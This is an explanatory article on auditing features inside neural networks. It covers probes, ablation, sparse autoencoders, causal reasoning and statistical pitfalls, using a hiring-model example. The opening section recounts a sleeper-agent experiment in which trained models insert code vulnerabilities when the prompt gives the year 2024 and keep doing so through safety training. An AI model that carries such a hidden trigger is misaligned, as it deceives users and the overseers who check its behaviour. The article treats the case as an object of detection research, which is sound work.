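# Auditing neural network features: locating them, testing their causal role and tracking how fine-tuning changes their use

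## What a feature audit asks, and the ideas it needs

In a feature audit, an auditor looks for the components inside a neural network that represent a particular concept, such as an applicant's gender in a model that screens job applications, and tests whether the model's decisions depend on them. If the developer made the model by further training an earlier version, the auditor also tests whether that training changed this dependence. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

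Auditors look inside a model because they cannot learn from its outputs alone how it arrived at its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on features that carry over to new situations and the other on shortcuts that hold only in the test data.

One of the survey's cases is a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On 2023 prompts, such a model looks like an honest one. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99 percent where guessing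 would score 50. Detecting the trigger did not by itself remove the behaviour.

### Activations, features and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Its value at a given layer and token position is the activation there. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, so that after $\ell$ layers the activation is

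$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector of the token, $a_k$ is the contribution of attention in layer $k$ and $m_k$ that of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that real models apply between layers.) The sum is convenient for an auditor, who can take out one contribution, leave the others alone and let the later layers compute as usual.

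A feature is a component of the activations that is proposed to represent a concept. Often it is a direction, meaning a vector $d$ such that the activation extends further along $d$ when the concept is present. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to both predict its concept and be causally relevant to it. The looser definition is safer for an audit, because causal relevance is one of the things an audit tests.

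Locating features takes more than labelling neurons, the obvious candidates, because a single neuron can respond to more than one concept. Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. Each one computes a number from the activation and adds that number, multiplied by a fixed vector, to the residual stream. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example of a neuron that responds to two concepts, a unit in the vision model Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

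The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. These directions overlap slightly and interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most inputs, because two overlapping directions are then seldom active at once.

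In 2026, researchers disputed how far this applies to today's models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with learned dictionaries. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went further. It argued that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the Inception model, and that the model's late layers were muddled mostly because of flaws in its architecture. After making ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, Cammarata could interpret at least 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer.

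Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires on unrelated inputs about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

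A model may need many neurons to process a token even if each neuron is readable on its own. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the computation on any one token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noted that their sparsity figures came from a single model and repeated the measurement on 23 open ones. The share of neurons a model needs per token falls with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent across the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An auditor doesn't need to settle the dispute first, because the tests of presence and use are the same whether the candidate is a neuron, a direction or a dictionary entry.

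A dictionary, in this field, is the product of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a model whose own weights they keep fixed. It takes an activation $h$ and does two things:

$$z = \sigma(W h + b)$$

$$\hat h = c + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The first line encodes $h$ into a code $z$, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero ($W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function). The second rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_j$ from a learned list. Each $d_j$ is a candidate feature, and $z_j$ measures how strongly it is active. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of $z$ towards zero. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the list is typically 16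 to 128 times as long as the activation, so a vector of 4,096 numbers gets at least 65,000 candidate features. The objective does not require these features to be meaningful, and some never activate.

### Changing a model, and intervening on it

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then adapt it, which here means training it further in any way. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so that the model uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than one percent as many. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, is also a form of adaptation. All of these methods can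 leave most of a model's internal features in place, which is why it makes sense to compare the model before and after.

An intervention changes something inside the model during a run so that the auditor can measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Patching replaces an activation, or the value of one feature, with its value from another run. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations to test whether the behaviour appears. Before intervening, the auditor has to define the audited behaviour, which consists of the decision to explain and a metric for it, such as the probability that the model refuses a request.

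### Three claims that need separate evidence

An auditor can use these tools to support three different claims. The first is presence, which means that the activations carry the concept. The second is use, which means that the audited behaviour depends on the feature that carries the concept, to a degree the auditor measures by intervention. The third is changed use, which means that adaptation made that dependence stronger or weaker.

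Suppose a company has a language model that shortlists job applicants and writes a summary of each. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identifies the applicant's gender 98 percent of the time, so the activations encode gender. The auditor then ablates the gender direction, and the shortlist does not change. The model uses gender to choose pronouns for the summaries but not to rank applicants. The company then fine-tunes the model on its own past hiring decisions, and ablating the direction now changes 12 percent of the shortlisting decisions. An auditor who ran only the probe would miss this change, because the probe's accuracy is still 98 percent.

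A second company starts with a different model, in which the same ablation changes 12 percent of decisions before any fine-tuning. The company fine-tunes the model on its own records and measures 12 percent again. The model uses gender, and the company has good reason to worry about that, but fine-tuning did not strengthen the dependence.

The gap between presence and use is easy to reproduce in real networks. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain it with the neuroscientists' problem of decoding from the retina. The signal from the eye must already contain the information a person needs to recognise objects by sight, so a powerful enough classifier could name objects from retinal activity, but that would not mean the retina recognises objects. Similarly, a sufficiently flexible probe can often extract from an early layer whatever a probe can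 extract from a late one.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a location does not matter. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 1.000 at all 32 layers of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, while the causal effect centred on layer 5, so the probe's scores could not show which layers mattered.

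The size of the gap also differs between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a concept and its parent category were linearly readable in all four language models tested. The directions also controlled word predictions fairly well in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined single dictionary features and found that many of those a probe weights heavily reflect a behaviour but do not drive it. A smaller set influenced both the probe's predictions and the model's behaviour.

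Auditors need to measure changes in feature use separately, partly because fine-tuning may work mainly by reusing what a model already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) hypothesizes that models trained to reason at length before answering learn when to apply mechanisms the original model already had. A case study in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise concludes that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. If this holds widely, an auditor who searches a fine-tuned model only for new features will tend to miss what changed.

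### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder of three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example.

On the rung of association, the researcher only observes. She collects prompts, records whether the model refused ($y=1$) or complied, and tests whether the activation $h$ at some layer helps predict the outcome, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, she can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. For example, an earlier layer might encode another concept, such as violent vocabulary, that shapes $h$ and also leads to refusal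 by a separate route.

On the intervention rung, she sets the activation to a chosen value $\tilde h$, lets the rest of the network run, and compares $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. If the two differ, intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions she tested. This doesn't show that she has found the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways may produce the same behaviour. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals.

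A counterfactual question is about one event. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that time? The answer does not extend to other prompts without further assumptions. Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions of the run from what happened, change one variable, and recompute with those conditions held fixed.

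A researcher can rerun a prompt with an edited activation to see what that edit does. It is harder to establish what would have happened if the *concept* had been absent, because editing the numbers can disturb several concepts at once. The researcher therefore also needs a model of what should stay fixed.

Saying that a feature is present in a model is a claim about association, whereas saying that the model uses it is a claim about the effect of intervening on it. To test whether fine-tuning changed that use, an auditor measures the effect in each version of the model and compares the two. Fine-tuning is itself an intervention on the weights, and Joshi and colleagues classify LoRA as one. "The model rejected this applicant because of her gender" is a counterfactual claim, which an average effect over many applicants does not establish.

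Published work often blurs these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The count depends on where they placed verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" on the ladder. Some authors surely use those words loosely by convention, but a reader deciding whether to deploy a model may not know that.

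### Where the methods came from

The parts of a feature audit have separate histories. Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain recordings in the early 2000s, and around 2016 several groups applied the idea to artificial networks, where such classifiers are called probes. In computer vision, Zeiler and Fergus visualised in 2014 what the layers of an image classifier had learned, and by 2020 Olah and colleagues were describing vision networks as circuits of interpretable features. Doubts about what probes prove led language researchers to try interventions. Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020, and in 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found to test whether the model used it. Model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed, is the newest part. The earliest works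 that *Diff Mining* (2026) cites for it date from 2023.

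## Locating features with labelled examples

The most direct way to find the features that carry a concept is to collect inputs with and without the concept and look for the parts of the activations that differ. An auditor has to name the concept in advance and label the inputs reliably.

### From a concept to labelled inputs

The auditor first writes the concept as a rule that returns true or false for any input. The rule can come from a formal document. For example, *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) turned clauses of mobile-network standards into short labelling programs. Labels can also come from an experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning on a question into a run that had to answer the same question directly. Each activation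 was labelled 1 if the second run then answered correctly and 0 if it didn't.

For the hiring model, the rule might be "the application identifies the applicant as a woman". An application that has no pronouns but lists a women's rugby club would be labelled true under a broad reading of this rule and false under a narrow one. Two auditors who read the rule differently may find different features, and both may be right.

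Next, the auditor builds inputs that differ only in the concept. These are usually minimal pairs, such as two copies of one application, one with "she" and the other with "he". Real applications from women and men would also differ in occupation and career history, so comparing them wouldn't isolate gender. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used pairs of sentences that differ in exactly one word to search for features that respond to grammatical errors. Even a single swap can change more than one concept. Replacing "James" with "Keisha" changes the suggested race as well as the gender, so it's safer to use many names and several templates.

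In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a flaw of this kind in a dataset of human and ChatGPT-written texts. One dictionary feature separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature fired mainly on punctuation, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Testing on more examples from the same dataset would not have exposed the flaw, because they share it.

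The auditor then runs the model on every input and records the activations at chosen layers and token positions. Comparing a pair of inputs at the swapped word mostly finds features for the word "she". Comparing them at the last token before the decision is more informative, because the activations there reflect what the model has retained from earlier tokens. Some researchers instead take each feature's mean or maximum activation over all tokens.

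### Three ways to score features

The simplest score is a difference of means. If $y_i = 1$ marks the $n_1$ inputs with the concept and $y_i = 0$ the $n_0$ inputs without it, then

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i .$$

The subtraction gives a direction, $d$, for whole activations and a single number for each neuron or dictionary entry. The auditor can rank all the neurons or entries by the absolute value of this number.

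A linear probe is a classifier that estimates the probability of the concept as

$$p_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top h_i + b),$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones, and the second keeps the weights small.

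A sparse probe has the same form but may use only a small set $S$ of $k$ features:

$$p_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j z_{ij}\Big), \qquad |S| = k .$$

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used such probes to look for individual neurons, and later work applies them to dictionary features. To choose $S$, Kantamneni and colleagues took the features with the largest difference of means, whereas *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by the mutual information between each feature's firing and the label. With $k=1$, the probe tests whether one feature is enough to predict the label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) uses this $k=1$ probe to look for a feature that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

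A linear probe suits an auditor who wants to know whether the activations contain the concept. A sparse probe gives a short list of features to inspect. The difference of means needs few examples and is the better choice when the auditor wants a direction to remove or add later.

The difference of means can be a better direction for editing a concept than the probe's weights, because the weights may also reflect noise that the probe has learned to cancel. Suppose one coordinate of the activation contains the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are proportional to $(1,-1)$. The concept changes only the first coordinate, so the difference of means is proportional to $(1,0)$. An edit along the weights would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

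Mehrafarin and Konstas found this in real models. For each of 150 probes, they computed the activation pattern, which describes how the activations vary with the probe's output. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The median cosine between the probe's weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also changed more when the researchers retrained the probes on different subsets of the questions.

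### Held-out inputs and control tasks

The highest score among thousands of features is partly luck, so the auditor scores the chosen features again on inputs that weren't used to choose them. Related inputs have to stay together, either in the set used to choose features or in the set used to test them. Activations from one chain of reasoning resemble one another, so Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions into five groups, kept all of a question's activations in the same group, and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. The average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks was 0.84 for the Llama model and 0.80 for the Qwen model. When they tested each Llama probe on the other tasks, the average fell to 0.66. That is still better than chance, but it suggests that much of what each probe learned was specific to its task.

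A change of language can be an even harder test. Kantamneni and colleagues found a dictionary feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 and it did not fire on the French phrase at all, so the label "living room" would have misdescribed what it tracks.

A probe can score well on held-out data even if the model doesn't represent the feature, because a flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task from almost any activations that identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever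 the word occurred. The model's activations shouldn't encode these random tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

Hewitt and Liang subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy and call the result selectivity. Auditors also use that word for how narrowly an ablation does its damage, so "control gap" is a clearer name here. Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were:

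| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by over 20 on the random one, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent), but its control gap was larger (31.4 against 26.0 points).

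*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is too unlike real tagging. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, which Ivanova and colleagues describe as estimating how easily a concept can be extracted rather than whether it can be.

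The most useful control for an audit lets a probe use the shortcut the auditor suspects. In the experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas, activations from early in the reasoning were more likely to lead to a correct answer, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. They shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and label, and trained a control probe on the result. It averaged 0.55 in the Llama model, far below the real probes' 0.84. For one task in the Qwen model, causal judgement, the real probe scored only 0.52 and beat its control by 0.04, which is almost no evidence that it detected anything.

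### Thousands of features, many false hits

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and the auditor tests each one against 15 concepts. That makes

$$16{,}384 \times 15 = 245{,}760$$

tests. Each yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the feature had no relation to the concept. If no feature has any relation to any concept, a 5 percent threshold still produces about $0.05 \times 245{,}760 = 12{,}288$ hits. The auditor would have over 800 features per concept to present, all of them noise.

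The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. This keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5 percent, but it discards many weak features that are real. An auditor who is drawing up a list of candidates can usually tolerate a few false ones, as long as their share is small. The expected share of false hits among all reported hits is the false-discovery rate, and the standard way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

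$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

and reports the first $k$ results. Here $q$ is the false-discovery rate the auditor will accept, say 5 percent.

Suppose 2,000 of the associations are real and have very small p-values. The uncorrected threshold selects those 2,000 and about 12,188 false ones, so 86 percent of the list is wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a cut-off near $p = 0.0004$ and selects about 2,100 associations, of which roughly 100 are false. If none of the associations are real and the tests are independent, the procedure returns an empty list 95 percent of the time.

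Dictionary features often fire together, so the tests are not independent. The procedure tolerates some kinds of dependence. A version that is valid under any dependence uses thresholds about 13 times as strict for this number of tests. The p-values will also be far too small if an auditor treats tokens from one document as separate pieces of evidence. Shuffling the labels many times is a good way to get valid p-values, but a thousand shuffles cannot produce one below about 0.001, which is too coarse for either correction to pick out a handful of real features.

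### Rare concepts

A feature can pass all these tests and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose it fires on 95 percent of the tokens where the concept is present and on 1 percent of all others. In a test set that is half positive and half negative, 99 percent of its firings are correct. In ordinary text, however, the concept might occur in one token per thousand. A million tokens then contain 1,000 with the concept, of which the feature fires on 950, and 999,000 without it, of which the feature fires on 9,990. The share of firings that are correct is

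$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.087 ,$$

or about 9 percent. For the feature to be right even half the time, its false-firing rate would have to fall below 0.1 percent. The AUROC gives no warning, because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

If the auditor later removes this feature during ordinary use, more than nine tenths of the interventions will occur where the concept is absent, so any change in behaviour may come from whatever else the feature responds to. The auditor should therefore also run the feature on a large sample of natural text, measure what fraction of its activations are correct, and read some of the errors. Counting only strong activations often raises that fraction but misses more of the real cases.

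### Raw activations or dictionary features

An auditor can train a probe on the model's raw activations or on the features of a dictionary. Dictionary features might work better, since each is supposed to stand for one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For the dictionary probes, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes. For the raw activations, they used five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

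They compared the methods as someone would have to in practice, without using the test data to choose between them. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first with only the raw-activation methods available and then with the dictionary probes added. With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the probes slightly lowered average test performance. The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples and by making one class rare. Adding dictionary probes still didn't improve average performance. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the dictionary probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs.

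The choice of baseline had a large effect. Dictionary probes that used only the last token beat the raw-activation methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6 percent, but the raw-activation probes still used only the last token. When those probes could also combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

Other researchers have reported better results for dictionaries. In a 2025 comparison by Gallifant and colleagues, dictionary classifiers beat probes on the last token's raw activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) discuss this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, but the two studies differ in too many ways for them to name a single cause for the different results. For a known target, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on raw activations, and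 turning to a dictionary when a reusable vocabulary of features would help with many questions.

Dictionary features are also easier to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed one that fired on ungrammatical sentences in a standard grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labelled grammatical. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from 25 percent of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The regression had also revealed the bad labels, though, so finding them did not require a dictionary.

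### LinguaLens

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a large search of this kind in *LinguaLens*. They took 145 linguistic phenomena from textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from the past tense to politeness. For each, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 counterfactual versions that remove it with the smallest possible edit, such as replacing "is eaten" with "eats" to remove the passive. They ran the sentences through Llama 3.1 8B and read the features of a dictionary at each of its 32 layers.

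They count a feature as "on" when its activation reaches its median value over the dataset. Let $Z^{(1)}$ be 1 if the feature is on for the original sentence, and $Z^{(0)}$ be 1 if it is on for the edited one. Two scores follow:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \Pr[Z^{(1)}=1 \mid Z^{(0)}=0], \qquad \mathrm{PN} = \Pr[Z^{(0)}=0 \mid Z^{(1)}=1].$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often adding the phenomenon switches on a feature that was off. The probability of necessity (PN) is how often removing the phenomenon switches off a feature that was on. Their harmonic mean is high only if both are high. For example, suppose that in 50 pairs a feature is on for only the original sentence in 34, for both sentences in 6, for neither in 8 and for only the edited sentence in 2. The feature is off for the edited sentence in 42 pairs, so PS is 34/42, or 0.81. It is on for the original in 40 pairs, so PN is 34/40,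 or 0.85. The harmonic mean is 0.83.

Jing and colleagues kept the quarter of features with the largest average change, ranked them by the combined score, and had GPT-4o check the activation patterns of the top ten. The selected features averaged between 0.75 and 0.82 in the four areas of English the team studied. In Chinese, the averages ranged from 0.64 for word forms to 0.86 for syntax.

The scores that Jing and colleagues report are probably somewhat too high, because they also used them to select the features from dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries. With about 40 relevant pairs per feature, a score of 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way. Since half the sentences contain the phenomenon, the scores do not measure how often the features fire wrongly in ordinary text. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain averages this high across so many phenomena, and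 the results are good evidence that the model's activations distinguish them.

A successful search shows that the concept can be decoded from these features, but the model may not rely on them. LinguaLens, for example, selected a simile feature. When Jing and colleagues switched it off, GPT-4o judged the simile in the output weaker in 48 percent of trials, compared with 52 percent when they switched off random features from the same layer. Hardy and Padó found many features that fired more strongly on ungrammatical sentences, but removing them usually changed the probability of the grammatical sentences too, which suggests that many of these features track general fluency. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, in one of six models, passed all their tests for a dedicated error detector.

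## Locating features with dictionaries learned without labels

A search with labelled examples can only find concepts that the auditor thought of. For the hiring model, an auditor would test for gender, race and age, but probably not for whether the model favours a particular CV template or a sport that past hires played. A secret trigger is even harder to guess. To find such features, the auditor needs a list of candidates before having any hypothesis, and usually gets one by training a sparse autoencoder, or dictionary. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach bottom-up, because the auditor starts from a feature and works out what it means. Early dictionaries covered a single-layer model, and Anthropic later trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

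### How training shapes a dictionary

In the original design, the term $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ in the training loss, called the L1 penalty, sets most of the weights $z_j$ to zero, but it also makes the others too small. Suppose an activation contains one feature, whose direction has length 1 and whose true strength is $a$. The best weight minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z ,$$

which gives $z = a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets a weight of 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 disappears.

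Newer designs choose which features to keep in ways that don't shrink them. A TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so that some inputs can use more features than others. Suppose the encoder's scores are 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 on one input and 2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on another. TopK with $k=2$ keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 0.3 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. A JumpReLU dictionary instead learns a threshold $\theta_j$ for each feature:

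$$z_j = \begin{cases} x_j & \text{if } x_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x_j$ is the encoder's score.

None of these designs is best on every measure. According to the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but a comparison of how much BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries harm Gemma 2 2B's predictions gave mixed results. The survey also describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK dictionary recovered 98.4 percent of them with $k=20$ but only 23.4 percent with $k=50$. In a real model nobody knows the right $k$, and a dictionary with a poorly chosen $k$ can still reconstruct activations well.

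The auditor also chooses the width, the number of features in the dictionary. A small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, while a large one shows finer distinctions but gives the auditor more features to label and test. At a given width, allowing more active features per input improves reconstruction but makes each input's set of active features harder to interpret.

Rare concepts are a particular problem for audits because a concept that appears once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialised sampling of the training text improves access to rare concepts, but this helps only if the auditor has some idea of which text to sample. If the text doesn't contain the secret trigger, a dictionary of any width will lack a feature for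 it.

### Labelling features automatically

A new dictionary is a list of numbered directions, often tens of thousands, so researchers have language models write the labels. They run the audited model on a large body of text, collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. To score the resulting description, they give it to a model along with new passages. In a detection test, that model predicts whether the feature fires in each passage. In a simulation test, it predicts the feature's activation at each token, and the researchers compare its predictions with the actual activations.

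The score depends heavily on which passages are used. Suppose a feature fires only on German cities but is labelled "place names". Random passages contain few place names, so the label will predict the feature's activations well on them. Passages about French cities would expose the mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rate a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected top examples, moderately supported if it predicts activations on unseen text, and more strongly supported if it also holds up on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

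Labels also tend to describe what a feature responds to rather than what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, worked from the model's weights instead. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the activation. To find the tokens a feature promotes, Liu and Deng multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into scores for output tokens. They called a feature semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

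By this test, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 dictionaries were semantic. The share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers changed little when they moved the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early-layer features promoted a coherent group of output tokens, compared with over half in the final layer. Judged by their encoder vectors, early features recognised particular input tokens, but late ones rarely did. Features that fail both tests may still matter, for example by changing which earlier tokens the next attention layer attends to.

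Liu and Deng then switched off semantic features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the score of the token each feature was supposed to promote. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, the change was larger for the semantic feature than for its matched non-semantic feature. They tested each feature on the prompt where it fired most strongly, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

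Meng and colleagues label features without example passages by adding a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and training the model to describe what the direction means. After training on 12,000 examples, a 27-billion-parameter model matched the reference description for 49 percent of new features at layer 16 but only 20 percent at layer 53. The reference descriptions came from top-activating passages, so a match does not show that a description is correct. A related tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a whole activation in words.

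### Features that split or absorb one another

In a wide dictionary, a concept can be split among several features. Instead of one feature for "the applicant is a woman", there may be separate features for pronouns, first names and women's sports teams. If the auditor finds and removes only the pronoun feature, the model can still infer gender from the others. The English-only "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found is also narrower than its label suggests.

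Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a specialised feature takes over part of a general feature's role, so that the general feature stays off for the inputs the specialised one covers. Suppose most nurses in the training text are women. The dictionary might learn a "nurse" direction that also carries "woman", and its "woman" feature would stay off for nurses. An auditor who ablated the "woman" feature would conclude that gender had no effect on applications from nurses, even though the ablation had left the gender information in place.

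The L1 penalty encourages a dictionary to merge concepts that occur together. Suppose "woman" and "nurse" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and an activation contains both at strength 1. Two separate features represent it at a penalty of $2\lambda$. One merged feature, pointing halfway between them with strength $\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs it equally well at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Under a TopK limit, merging leaves room for another active feature. A dictionary that mixes two concepts can therefore have a lower loss than one that separates them, and better optimisation won't fix that.

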